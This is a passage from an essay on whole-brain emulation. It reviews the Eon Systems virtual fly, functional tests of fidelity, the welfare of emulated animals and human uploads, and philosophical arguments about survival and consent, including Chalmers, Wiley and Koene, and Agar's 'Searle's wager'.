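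But the model leaves out a lot. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, so inhibiting one does nothing unless something else has already excited it. The model treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as if they simply excited the neurons they connect to. It omits the shapes of neurons, the direct electrical junctions between them, hunger and learning. Each trial lasted one simulated second.

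### From a brain model to an "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems announced that it had put this model in a virtual body. Futurism quotes Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross describing the result as the first whole-brain emulation to close the loop "from perception to action". In the company's video, a fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae, and then eats.

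Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how sensing a banana leads the virtual fly to walk. When the virtual body touches sugar, the software activates the matching taste neurons in the brain model. It runs the model for 15 milliseconds, then reads a few *descending neurons*, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Separate control programs, trained to imitate real flies, turn those readings into leg movements. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensory input changes, and the cycle repeats.

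The brain model therefore influences when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but it doesn't compute the leg movements. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons. The team used only a few and set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Eon Systems calls the simulated visual system "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The company also accepts that the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

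The announcement was less cautious. Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload* quotes its claim that the original model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. The published figure was 91 per cent, though the model got 101 of the 106 neuron types (about 95 per cent) right in the proboscis test.

The virtual fly with a worm's wiring was a response to this announcement. Tuthill and his colleagues connected the fly's body sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained a separate network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly's ability to move its legs came entirely from this training. They think a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, although one reviewer asked them to test this instead of assuming it. Srinivas Turaga, who models connectomes at Janelia, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions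 about connectome models* that Eon hadn't published enough detail to show that its fly model was more accurate than a random network. Philip Shiu, who now works for Eon, conceded that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin.

The evidence for the brain model is much better than that for the embodied fly. Shiu and colleagues showed that scrambling the model's wiring ruined its feeding response, but nobody has shown the same for the embodied fly's walking.

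The male fly connectome of September 2026 should eventually help, because it includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body. Modellers could use it to replace some of Eon's hand-chosen connections with real ones. But members of the public used it first. Google, which had worked on the map, announced it on a Thursday. By the following Monday, software engineers were showing it playing the video games Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Other people used it to control a robot and to trade cryptocurrency.

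Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source he could find, and most didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. In one, a simulated fly played Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. Its creator said the fly was overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. It barely used what it saw. Some projects train a flexible program on top of the connectome and others adjust the connectome itself until the game goes well, so in both cases the fly's own wiring hardly matters.

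Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but modellers have to guess the strength and speed of those synapses, borrow the values from other studies, or fit them. The result may be a useful model of fly circuits, but it isn't an emulation of the fly whose brain was imaged.

### What precaution requires for a virtual fly

Some people found the demonstrations disturbing, and one Reddit user suggested that the virtual fly was being tortured. Mineault replies that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Nobody can be certain of that without a test for consciousness, but he has good grounds for saying so. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology would point out that the model has no living tissue. Even a functionalist has little reason to think the model feels anything, because it leaves out so much of the fly's organisation.

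In a game, players might singe the virtual fly and watch it jump away. The software would activate some heat-sensing neurons, read a few descending neurons, and start a jumping program that somebody had trained in advance. The jump would be very weak evidence of pain, even though it would look like a reaction to it.

Under Sandberg's principle of assuming the most, the players should treat the virtual fly as they would treat a living one. This requires little of them because, as MacSurfer points out, even the strictest laboratory standards place few restrictions on what researchers do to invertebrates. If real flies deserve better, so would a faithful emulation of one. The principle can't settle whether they do, since it only gives the emulation whatever protection the living animal has.

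Weighting the harm by its probability gives a similar answer for now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a one-in-five chance that living flies can suffer, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model preserves this ability if they can. The chance that the virtual fly suffers is then

$$0.2\times 0.001=0.0002,$$

or one in 5,000, which is below the threshold of one in a thousand that Sebo and Long use. Without the threshold, a million plays would have an expected harm equal to 200 singed flies. That is a reason not to make the game, which has no serious purpose, but it is hardly a reason to stop research. Fly models might even spare living animals. Braathen, in *Trym Braathen's quick takes*, suggests that replacing the billions of flies used in laboratories would be a huge gain for animal welfare, though he grew less confident that Eon's model was a full emulation after reading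 how it worked.

A proportionate policy would also specify which improvements to a model should prompt a new assessment. The possibility of suffering would be much harder to dismiss in a model that is active without outside stimulation, simulates the chemicals that change a fly's internal state, and learns to avoid whatever harmed it. If a singed fly stayed agitated for minutes because of its simulated chemistry rather than a timer in the game, its makers should treat its suffering as a realistic possibility.

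### Testing fidelity by function

A realistic walk proves little, so researchers need better tests. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose comparing an emulation with its original on a large set of measurements. They assume that uploading will work and ask how to tell how well it has worked.

Some of their tests would measure how often the simulated neurons fire, how the gaps between spikes vary, which cells fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These tests can expose faults that nobody would see in behaviour. For example, a computer advances an emulation in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons start firing in artificial synchrony. Engineers can detect this error by rerunning the emulation with shorter steps and seeing whether the synchrony disappears.

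Other tests look at what the upload can do. It might find its way through a maze, recall a picture after a delay, or name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. It should also remember private events from the original's life and keep the skills of his profession. Its results should match the original's, weaknesses included, so the upload of a dyslexic man would fail if it read fluently. Linssen and Koene suggest testing soon after the procedure, because an upload's personality and goals may shift as it gets used to its new life, and later tests couldn't distinguish those changes from errors in the scan.

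Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". One reason is that an emulation may do well only on the tests its makers used to adjust it, like the Beat Saber fly that could play only one song. An independent team could reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret until the emulation was finished. It could also run the tests on deliberately wrong versions, with shuffled connections or another person's wiring. If these versions also passed, passing would not be evidence that the emulation was right.

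Comparing simulated neurons with real ones also requires recordings from the original brain. Recordings from a human brain will be sparse, so tests of a human upload would have to rely mostly on behaviour, and a biologically meaningless model can pass behavioural tests. A reviewer of the worm-brained fly asked how its makers could have discovered that the model was meaningless if they hadn't known from the start. They have no general answer yet, beyond grounding every part of a model in biology and checking the model's predictions by experiment.

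Functional tests can't show that an emulation feels anything either, but if it is conscious, they can give evidence about whether it is suffering. Overactive pain circuits in an emulated mouse would show up in its simulated neurons even if another fault had left it unable to move or squeal. Welfare checks should therefore include the network tests as well as observations of the animal's behavior.

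### Looking after virtual animals

Sandberg's analogy between virtual and real animals applies to living conditions as well as to experiments. A laboratory has to give living mice food, bedding and usually company. An emulated mouse that spends weeks without a working body or anything to smell may be badly off even if no experiment causes it pain. A committee that would object to keeping a living mouse in the dark should also ask what an emulated mouse can sense.

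Pain should be easier to prevent in software than in an animal. Shiu and colleagues silenced neurons in their model one at a time by deleting their output, which takes a line of code and avoids drug side effects such as liver damage. A team with a mouse emulation could do the same to the neurons that carry pain signals, or use a virtual painkiller, as Sandberg suggests. But it would have to know which neurons to silence, and this would not prevent fear, hunger or breathlessness, which use other circuits. It would also change the emulation the team was trying to test. The team could test the pain circuit separately, in an isolated piece of simulated tissue, and keep it switched off whenever the whole brain was running. This might miss some errors, but early mouse emulations will contain so many others that the loss seems worth accepting.

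The harder problem is that building virtual animals requires living ones. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg thinks accurate simulations will probably require tests on laboratory animals first. Even the modest fly model depended on such tests. To check its predictions about the 106 neuron types, Shiu and colleagues tested ten flies for each type, fixing them to glass slides with nail polish.

A project that promises to spare animals should therefore count the ones it uses. If a mouse emulation took 5,000 living mice to build and each experiment it replaced would have used 100, it would save mice overall only after replacing 50 experiments. That might happen quickly if many laboratories shared a good emulation, but it might never happen if ten companies each built their own in secret, or if scientists trusted the results so little that they repeated every experiment on living mice.

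### The first human emulations

The first attempt to run a human emulation will probably go wrong. Linssen and Koene note that software used to reconstruct a fly larva's brain missed some synapses. If synapses store memories, the same error in a human emulation could erase some of the person's memories. Faulty timing could make neurons fire together, as they do in an epileptic seizure. Linssen and Koene also warn that cheap emulations might be prone to mental illness, including disorders that no biological brain has had.

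If such an upload is conscious, it may wake up unable to see, speak or remember why it is there. Nobody can ask it beforehand whether it would accept this, because it doesn't exist until someone runs the model. The original can agree to the scan and leave instructions, but is guessing about a condition no human has ever been in. An accurate upload will remember agreeing, but a badly damaged one, which most needs protection, may not.

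Engineers could limit the harm by starting with very short runs. A few simulated seconds would be enough to check for abnormal firing, and the upload would have little time to become frightened. Engineers should fix the faults they find this way before trying any test that requires the upload to be awake for an hour. They should also give it a simple way to say "stop", perhaps by moving one virtual finger, and check that the signal works before anything else.

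Short runs can also cause harm. Engineers rarely get software right on the first attempt, and each new attempt would start from the same scan. A successful upload might come after several hundred failures, none of which it would remember. From its point of view, it went to sleep in a clinic and woke up in a computer. But if the earlier versions were conscious, each went through a frightening few seconds, and that matters even though nobody remembers it. The team should therefore find as many faults as it can by first testing emulated animals and separate pieces of simulated human tissue.

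### Choosing the first candidate

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) ask who should be uploaded first. Because they think an upload will inevitably become superintelligent, they want a volunteer who is compassionate, content with life and not very interested in power. Candidates should be between 21 and 65, with no brain injury, serious mental disorder or conviction for a violent crime. Applicants worldwide would take personality tests, and a small group would then live with the researchers for as long as the project allowed. This would give the researchers time to get to know them and the applicants time to change their minds.

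Several of these suggestions make sense even if uploads never become superintelligent. Feygin and colleagues would exclude the research team and their relatives, who might feel pressured to volunteer and whose friends couldn't judge them objectively. They would prefer to upload several people at once, so that each has company. They also want the volunteer's close relations to give informed consent, because the upload's memories would reveal their secrets too. Excluding people with schizophrenia, for instance, would make it easier to tell a symptom of the original person's illness from a fault in the emulation.

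Their preference for someone passive who avoids conflict is a mistake, though. The staff will depend on the first upload's complaints to find out what is wrong with it. A person who hates making a fuss might put up with severe pain for days, so it would be better to choose someone who complains early and clearly.

Feygin and colleagues also plan lifelong support for the volunteer after the scan, which assumes that he survives it. If the first method is destructive, a healthy 30-year-old would give up perhaps 50 years of biological life for an experiment that will probably fail. Someone who is about to die has much less to lose. But a dying person may be desperate and easily persuaded that the procedure offers more hope than it does, so he would need independent advice. The best candidate for a destructive scan might be someone over 65 with a fatal illness that has spared the brain. He should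 have spent years taking the tests that his upload will take, so that the upload's results can be compared with his.

Fair selection matters less when choosing one such person, or a few, than in a large human trial, where the risks fall on many people.

### Pausing or ending a failed version

If an upload is in distress and the staff don't know why, they should pause it. It won't feel the wait, and they can look for the fault in the saved file. But a paused upload can't remind anybody that it is there, so a pause for repairs could become permanent. To prevent this, the team should set a date for reviewing the case and have somebody from outside the team attend.

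The staff also have to decide what counts as a repair. Linssen and Koene point out that operators could replace whole classes of neurons in a running emulation. If an upload keeps begging the staff to end its life, they might find and restore the missing synapses causing its misery, or they might adjust its brain until it stops begging. Either change would calm the upload, but only the first would treat the problem. As a rule, staff should make changes that bring the emulation closer to the brain they scanned, and should make other changes only if the upload understands them and agrees. Relieving pain in an emergency is a reasonable exception.

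Some versions will be beyond repair. Linssen and Koene compare an upload that asks its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups to a patient who requests euthanasia. If it understands its situation and keeps asking after the staff have tried to help, there is a strong case for respecting its wishes, at least where the law would allow the same for a human patient. If a damaged upload can't understand the question, the staff would have to rely on the original's instructions, as doctors do when a patient can no longer decide, and on whether the upload seems to get anything out of its life. If it suffers constantly and nobody knows how to help, continuing to run it is hard to defend.

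Feygin and colleagues consider an upload that works perfectly but refuses to continue the research. They ask whether ending it would be ethical, and whether a contract the original person signed could bind it. A human volunteer may leave a medical experiment at any time, whatever he has signed, and nobody may kill him for leaving. A conscious upload should have the same rights. Since it can't leave the computer, somebody would have to keep running it after it stopped being useful, and the project should set aside money for that before the first scan.

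## Choosing for oneself: survival, risk and consent

Suppose the research succeeds and a clinic sells uploading as a way to live longer. Its earlier uploads pass every functional test and say they are glad they did it. A patient still has to ask whether he would wake up in the computer, or die on the table while someone else woke up with his memories.

An upload could be conscious without being the person who was uploaded. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has exactly the same kind of experiences. If somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. A faithful upload might be a digital twin like this.

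### Four accounts of survival

Philosophers disagree about what keeps someone the same person over time. Most people never have to take a side, because a person's body and memories normally stay together.

On a *psychological* account, a person survives as long as his memories, character and intentions continue, each stage causing the next. On a *bodily* account, which Chalmers calls biological, he survives only if his brain or living body continues. On a *closest-continuer* account, he survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him, if any is close enough. On a *branching* account, he can survive as two or more beings at once.

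The table applies these accounts to the three routes, assuming that the upload is faithful and conscious.

| Account | Destructive uploading | Non-destructive uploading | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | He survives as the upload | Unclear, because the original and the upload both qualify | He survives |
| Bodily | He dies | He survives in his old body, and the upload is somebody else | He dies, perhaps at no exact moment |
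| Closest-continuer | He survives as the upload | He survives in his old body | He survives |
| Branching | He survives as the upload | He survives as both | He survives |

Some philosophers hold instead that identity is a *further fact*, which neither bodily nor psychological facts settle. If they are right, a doctor could know everything about the patient's brain and the upload and still not know whether the patient had survived.

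### When the original is still there

Chalmers's argument against surviving a destructive scan starts with a scan that leaves the brain intact. After a man called Dave is scanned, there are two people. BioDave has the original body, and DigiDave runs on the computer.

1. After non-destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave after destructive uploading either.

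So Dave does not survive destructive uploading.

Premise 1 is natural because nearly everyone would say that BioDave still owns the house and is married to Dave's wife. Premise 2 is plausible because DigiDave is the same in both cases, which differ only in what happens to a brain in another room.

A closest-continuer theorist rejects premise 2. He has to say that Dave wakes up as the upload if a technician destroys the old brain, but doesn't if the technician forgets to. That is hard to believe, because whether Dave is the man in the computer shouldn't depend on what happens to someone else down the corridor.

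Rejecting premise 1 by saying that both men are Dave would make them the same person, yet BioDave may have a cold while DigiDave has none. Derek Parfit accepted that a person who divides is not strictly identical to either of the resulting people, but thought that he has the relation that matters in survival to each of them. Chalmers considers this the best reply for someone who is optimistic about uploading.

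*Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, in Practical Ethics, describes the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe's proposal for deliberately branching a patient. Surgeons would separate the two halves of the brain, as they already do for some severe epilepsy, and connect each half to an empty artificial one. After the patient's consciousness had spread into the artificial halves, engineers would join those halves to each other. If the surgeons also reconnected the biological halves, there would be two minds. The article compares this to an early embryo splitting into identical twins, and suggests that the patient should ask whether what matters to him would continue, rather than whether he would survive.

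That is good advice for somebody who cares mainly that his projects and affections go on. But the patient in the example has an untreatable illness, and one of the two minds will still be dying in the hospital bed, remembering that it had hoped to escape. The branching account gives the patient no reason to expect to be the other mind, since he is related to both in the same way.

### One per cent a month

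Chalmers thinks gradual replacement is the safest route. He imagines surgeons replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months with silicon circuits that work in the same way.

1. At the end of each month, Dave is the same person as he was at the start of it.
2. If that is true of every month, the Dave with no neurons left is the original Dave.

So Dave survives.

Premise 2 is just the rule that if $a=b$ and $b=c$, then $a=c$. Anyone who rejects premise 1 has to identify a month in which Dave dies, but the surgeons can always make the steps smaller, until replacing a single neuron decides whether he lives. People lose neurons all the time, so if one neuron could matter that much, people might be dying without anyone noticing.

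A critic can answer that Dave dies gradually, with no exact moment of death. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive, and adds that the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain would then be slowly killing everyone too. A defender of the bodily account can reject the comparison, because ordinary turnover replaces molecules in a brain that stays alive, whereas after 100 months Dave no longer has a living brain.

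Chalmers also appeals to continuity of consciousness. If Dave stays awake throughout and his experience is continuous, there is one stream of consciousness, and very plausibly whoever had it at the start still has it at the end. This is probably the best argument for the gradual route. It assumes that the replacement parts support experience, which the fading qualia argument was supposed to show. An unbroken stream can't be necessary for survival, though, because people wake from general anaesthetics and nobody thinks they died.

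Chalmers then imagines speeding up the process. If Dave survives 100 months of replacement, he should survive the same replacement over hours, then minutes, then seconds. At the limit the surgeons replace everything at once, and it isn't obvious why that should kill him. So the argument that he survives gradual replacement becomes an argument that he survives destructive uploading. Chalmers thinks a pessimist should reply that the person survives because of the intermediate stages. Similarly, the ship of Theseus survives the replacement of its planks, while a duplicate built from scratch arguably isn't the same ship.

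### Whether going slowly helps

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, compare gradual replacement with scan-and-copy, their name for destructive uploading, and argue that the intermediate stages of replacement make no difference to identity. In their thought experiment, both methods work perfectly and the scan leads to a physical brain of artificial neurons instead of a program, so the two methods produce the same object, down to the last atom.

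Wiley and Koene connect the methods through an imaginary procedure in which flipping a switch transfers every neuron's function to its replacement at once. This differs from slow replacement only in speed. If slow replacement preserves the person and the switch kills him, either there is an exact speed at which patients start to die, or patients whose neurons are replaced faster wake up as some blend of themselves and a newcomer. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd, because all the resulting brains are the same. They also point out that slow replacement wouldn't be very slow. To finish in 100 days, the devices would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second. Even over the 100 months Chalmers suggests, they would have to replace more than 300 a second.

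The switch differs from scan-and-copy only in distance. An artificial neuron sits perhaps 10 to 100 thousandths of a millimetre from the neuron it replaces, while a copied brain may sit across the room. Joe Corabi and Susan Schneider objected that an uploaded person would have to jump through space from brain to computer. Wiley and Koene answer that every replaced neuron's function makes such a jump too, and that it would be odd if people survived short jumps but not long ones. They add that the tiny jumps in one brain come to hundreds or thousands of kilometres in total, but this proves little, because no single neuron's function jumps that far.

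A larger problem is that two objects can match atom for atom and still be different objects. A perfect forgery of a painting is not the painting, because it has a different history. Slow replacement gives the artificial brain a history in which each new part worked alongside the old ones for a while. Wiley and Koene reply that no measurement could ever show that this history matters, so the simpler theory leaves it out. But no measurement of Chalmers's twin would show that he isn't Chalmers, even though he is a different person.

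Some people think of a person as like a novel, which survives as long as one copy does. But few people would agree to be killed because another copy of them was safe.

Still, the argument is a problem for anyone who is sure that gradual replacement would save him and equally sure that scanning would kill him. He needs to explain why going slowly makes a difference, and feeling safer isn't a reason. The argument doesn't establish which belief he should change. Wiley and Koene think both methods preserve the person, but someone firmly convinced that scanning is death could conclude that gradual replacement is death too.

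They also set aside practical risk, which a patient can't do. A destructive scan happens once, but during gradual replacement, doctors who saw the patient's speech deteriorate in month 12 could stop with 88 per cent of his brain intact. But they would see only the faults that affect what he does. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares a patient whose experience is shrinking to somebody with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies every name she has forgotten. If the assistant were good enough and she didn't know about it, she would never find out how much she had lost.

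Gärtner and Clowes (2021), in *Slow Continuous Mind Uploading*, suspect that sceptics are right about both standard methods and propose a slower one. They start from the idea that a tool can become part of a person's mind if the person relies on it closely enough, and suggest that people may already be moving parts of their minds into internet services. Their method avoids cutting up a brain, but when the brain eventually dies, what remains may be closer to a very detailed record of the person than to the person.

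### What philosophers think

In 2020 the PhilPapers survey asked academic philosophers whether replacing a brain with a digital emulation is survival or death. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 54.23 per cent accepted or leaned towards death, 27.46 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival, and 18.80 per cent gave some other answer. The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because respondents could endorse more than one option. The figures cover 1,016 respondents and exclude those who skipped the question or didn't know enough about it.

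The survey also asked about a teletransporter, which destroys a person's body and builds a duplicate from new matter. 35.24 per cent chose survival and 40.06 per cent chose death. Both machines destroy the original brain, so doubts about whether a computer can be conscious probably explain some of the difference.

These answers depend heavily on theories of identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, supporters of a psychological account said by 67 to 22 that a person survives the teletransporter, while supporters of a bodily account said by 70 to 12 that they do not. In 2020 the psychological account was more popular than the bodily one, by 43.65 per cent to 19.07. So many philosophers seem to accept the theory most favourable to uploading and still think that uploading is death, or at least decline to call it survival.

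A patient shouldn't treat 27 per cent as his chance of waking up. Philosophers have no record of correct predictions about this, and many of the respondents probably thought about it for only a few minutes. But a patient who is 95 per cent sure that he would survive should have some idea why twice as many philosophers answered "death" as "survival".

### Searle's wager

Agar thinks the patient can decide without settling any of this. He calls his argument *Searle's wager*, after Pascal's argument that it is prudent to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. The patient has to bet either on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects uploads to be conscious and enormously intelligent, or on John Searle, the philosopher behind the Chinese Room argument, who thinks that a computer understands nothing.

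| | Kurzweil is right: the upload is conscious and is you | Searle is right: the upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse to upload** | A. You live, with whatever enhancements leave your brain intact, and miss the larger ones | B. You live, with the same enhancements, and escape being replaced by an unconscious machine |
| **Upload and destroy your brain** | C. You live longer, free of disease and with a much greater intellect | D. You are dead, and a machine has taken your place |

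Pascal argued that even a tiny chance that God exists was enough to justify belief, because the reward would be infinite. Agar admits that nothing in his own table is infinite, so the probabilities matter. He claims that giving Searle's view a 20 per cent chance of being right, or even less, makes it irrational to upload. Someone could therefore think Kurzweil is probably right, and defend his view, but still be foolish to bet their life on it.

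The table omits the possibility that the upload is conscious but is somebody else, in which case the patient dies, as in D. Including this possibility doesn't help Agar's opponents, because it makes the chance of dying higher than the chance that Searle is right.

Agar's argument that a 20 per cent risk makes uploading irrational requires D to be very bad and C to be only a little better than A. To show that D is very bad, he relies on Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who predicts that medicine will eventually add more than a year to people's lives for every year they live. Agar expects this to happen before anyone can upload, because uploading requires a nearly complete understanding of the brain. Candidates for uploading would then be healthy people with perhaps a thousand years ahead of them.

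For the second, Agar compares two lottery tickets. One gives a one-in-ten chance of $1 million, and the other a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. They pay the same on average, but most people would prefer the first, because the hundredth million does far less for them than the first. Agar thinks enhancement works the same way. Someone who already has a long healthy life, learns languages easily and plays better bridge has few desires left that only uploading could satisfy. That person may even have reason to fear uploading, because a vastly altered mind might stop caring about its children, a prospect that would horrify most parents.

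### Levy's objections and Agar's answer

In *Searle's Wager*, Levy (2011) replied to the version of the argument in which any chance of death rules uploading out. That principle forbids far too much because, as IEET says in its account of the debate, virtually every action carries some chance of death. A person who followed the principle couldn't drive to work, and even staying in bed carries some risk. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to be fatal than Agar supposes, but he doesn't claim that it would be rational.

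His other objection concerns the benefits. According to *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Levy argued that people judge an improvement by what they already have. To someone who expects to live eighty years, uploading may seem to add little to a thousand years of good health. People who have always expected a thousand years might long for more, just as a rich man may think a million dollars hardly worth winning. Agar had already used that example, and had answered that nobody can adopt the rich man's attitude before he is rich. But on Agar's own forecast, the people choosing whether to upload would already have a thousand years of good health to look forward to.

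Agar answered in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). He conceded that the risk of death has to be reasonable to worry about, not merely possible, and argued that this one is. If people with the same evidence and no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He imagines an all-knowing being who offers you a bet on your philosophical opinions. You win a small sum of money if they are correct and die if they aren't. Agar is confident that everything is physical, but he wouldn't take the bet.

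Most people wouldn't either, but *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* objects that this only restates the wager. The stakes also differ, because Agar's being offers pocket money and the clinic offers a longer life. A person might reasonably refuse the first and accept the second at the same odds.

On the benefits, Agar replied that Kurzweil's version of an uploaded life would be unattractive even to enhanced people. Kurzweil looks forward to intelligence spreading through the universe, and a mind that joined in might lose its individuality. This is a fair objection to Kurzweil's future, but it doesn't apply to an upload who wants to go on living much as before. Agar can still ask what such an upload gains over someone whose doctors keep his body young.

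### How much better the upload's life must be

A little arithmetic shows what is really in dispute. Let $L$ be the value to the patient of the life he would give up, and $U$ the value of his life as an upload if everything goes well. Let $p$ be the chance that the upload is both conscious and him, and count death as zero. Destructive uploading is the better bet on average if

$$pU>L,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad\frac{U}{L}>\frac{1}{p}.$$

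With Agar's 20 per cent chance of failure, $p=0.8$, so the bet is rational only if the upload's life would be worth more than 1.25 times the life the patient gives up. The 20 per cent doesn't make the bet irrational without Agar's claim that uploading would add little.

But $p$ has two parts, and the patient has to multiply them:

$$p=P(\text{conscious})\times P(\text{him, given that it is conscious}).$$

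If he puts the probability of consciousness at 0.8, and the probability of survival given consciousness at 0.7, then $p=0.56$ and the ratio rises to about 1.8. The table shows some other combinations, and all the probabilities here and in the table are invented.

| Upload is conscious | It is him, if conscious | $p$ | $U$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 times $L$ |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.4 times $L$ |
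| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 1.8 times $L$ |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 2.9 times $L$ |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 times $L$ |

A patient who trusts Chalmers might put his probability of surviving at 0.9 for gradual replacement and 0.7 for a destructive scan. If Wiley and Koene persuade him, he should use the same figure for both.

A patient with 40 good years left who values every year equally needs at least 50 years as an upload at the ratio of 1.25, or about 71 at 1.8. Agar's lottery tickets suggest that most people don't value every year equally when they gamble. Suppose that the value of a life grows with the square root of its length, so that four times as many years are worth twice as much. The patient then needs $1/p^2$ times as many years, which is about 63 years at $p=0.8$ and 128 at $p=0.56$. Even these would be easy to reach if uploads could live for many centuries, but not if the clinic can promise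 to stay in business for only 20 years.

Counting death as the worst outcome is too generous to the clinic, because the upload might be him and be in torment. Suppose that $p$ is 0.8 and there is also a 5 per cent chance of an outcome twice as bad as his remaining life is good. The ratio rises from 1.25 to

$$\frac{1+0.05\times 2}{0.8}\approx 1.4.$$

A guarantee that he could have himself switched off would bring it back down.

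The patient's other values can instead favour uploading. He may want his daughter to have someone who remembers her childhood, even if that person isn't him. With the probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, there is a 24 per cent chance that the upload is conscious but is another person. If the patient values that upload's life half as much as his own, the effective probability is $0.56+0.5\times 0.24=0.68$, and the ratio drops to about 1.5. Someone who agrees with Parfit that identity isn't what matters might not discount the upload's life at all.

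A healthy person can also wait. If he refuses at 40, he can still accept at 75, when he has less to lose, but nobody can reverse a destructive scan. So even someone who finds the ratios favourable has a reason to put off the scan. He would learn more by waiting about how often scans go wrong, though perhaps nothing about whether the uploads are conscious.

A non-destructive scan avoids the wager, because the patient keeps his brain. On a bodily or closest-continuer account, he also gains nothing from it for himself, except perhaps the upload's company. Agar still advises against it, because he doubts whether ordinary humans could live safely beside machines that keep getting more powerful.

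### When the patient is dying

A terminal illness makes $L$ small. Suppose the patient has six months left and would have 40 years as an upload, and that he values each year equally. He should accept if $p$ is greater than

$$\frac{L}{U}=\frac{0.5}{40}=0.0125,$$

or one chance in 80. Even a committed follower of Searle might admit to that much doubt. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for some people in this position.

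He also thinks there will be few of them, since he expects cures to come before uploading. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* points out that this doesn't help the person who has to decide. A patient with an incurable cancer gains nothing from the fact that a cure could reasonably have been expected by now. His decision depends on which treatments exist and which may arrive before he dies. If a drug trial has a 10 per cent chance of giving him 40 more years, $L$ is about 4.5 years instead of half a year, and $p$ has to be more than 0.11.

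Someone deciding whether to upload should also consider other last-resort treatments. *From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira 2025) begins with a car-crash victim who has a few hours to choose between an upload and a dangerous transplant of his brain into a new body. If both would give him equally good lives, he should upload when $p$ is higher than the chance that the transplant works, so at $p=0.56$ he should upload if that chance is below 56 per cent. But if he is convinced that he goes wherever his brain goes, he should choose the transplant, however poor the odds.

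If the patient waits until his last week to be scanned, he gives up almost no life, but a tumour or stroke may by then have destroyed what the scan was supposed to capture. The sensible time is probably when the illness begins to threaten his brain, which may be months before it would have killed him.

Some people already face a version of this choice. Chalmers notes that anyone with enough money or the right insurance can have his brain preserved at low temperature after death, in the hope that someone will later revive it or upload it. This doesn't shorten the patient's life, but it adds a technical risk to the philosophical ones. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reports that neuroscientists gave a median probability of around 40 per cent that anyone could emulate a whole brain from preserved tissue, although their answers varied widely.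 Combined with the invented figures above, this gives $0.4\times 0.56\approx 0.22$, before allowing for the chance that nobody in the future tries. Preservation may still be worth the money to somebody who would otherwise have no chance. He should leave clear instructions about whether to scan the brain destructively or wait for a way to revive it, because on a bodily account a destructive scan would remove his only hope.

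### What a candidate has to understand

Before ordinary surgery, a patient should know what the surgeon will do, what may go wrong and what else he could try. A candidate for uploading also needs to know that the procedure could succeed by every test and he could still be dead. A doctor could check this by asking him to explain in his own words how that might happen. If he answers that it can't, because the last 50 patients are all doing well, he hasn't understood the risk.

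The 50 uploads will be very persuasive, but faithful uploads would say the same things whether or not anyone survived uploading. Agar says their persuasiveness is no better a guide to the truth than a mortgage lender's. A clinic that puts candidates in touch with satisfied uploads should make sure the candidates also talk to someone who thinks uploading is death.

A candidate for non-destructive uploading has to understand that someone with his memories will almost certainly get up from the table in the same sore body, find that nothing has changed, and be disappointed. If the scan works, one person wakes up in the computer and another in the old body, so the procedure is not the coin toss that candidates may imagine, with an even chance of waking up in the computer. The person in the old body will still have his illness and his bills, and will also have a digital twin. The clinic will be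 relying on this person's consent, so it should ask the candidate beforehand how he would feel in that position.

Informed consent to uploading requires a fair picture of what is known and what isn't, which a patient can have without solving the problem of personal identity. Volunteers for the first heart transplants didn't know how it would feel. The patient must also be free to refuse. A dying man with no alternatives can still choose freely if his doctors don't exaggerate his chances. It is less clear that a healthy man chooses freely if he expects to lose his job to people who have already uploaded.

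### Consenting for the copy

The upload has to live with the results of a procedure that the patient agreed to. Whether he can consent on its behalf seems to depend on whether the upload is him, which nobody knows.

The most important point about consent is that a conscious upload may withdraw if it understands its situation, whether or not it is the same person as the patient. If it is the patient, it may change its mind, as any patient may. If it is somebody else, the patient never had the authority to bind it, because one adult can't sign away another's right to refuse.

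The patient can still consent to the scan, because it is done to his own brain. He can also permit someone to start the upload, just as prospective parents can decide to have a child without its consent. Like parents, he would need good grounds for expecting the upload's life to be worth living. But he can't agree in advance that the upload will work for the clinic, undergo tests or put up with pain.

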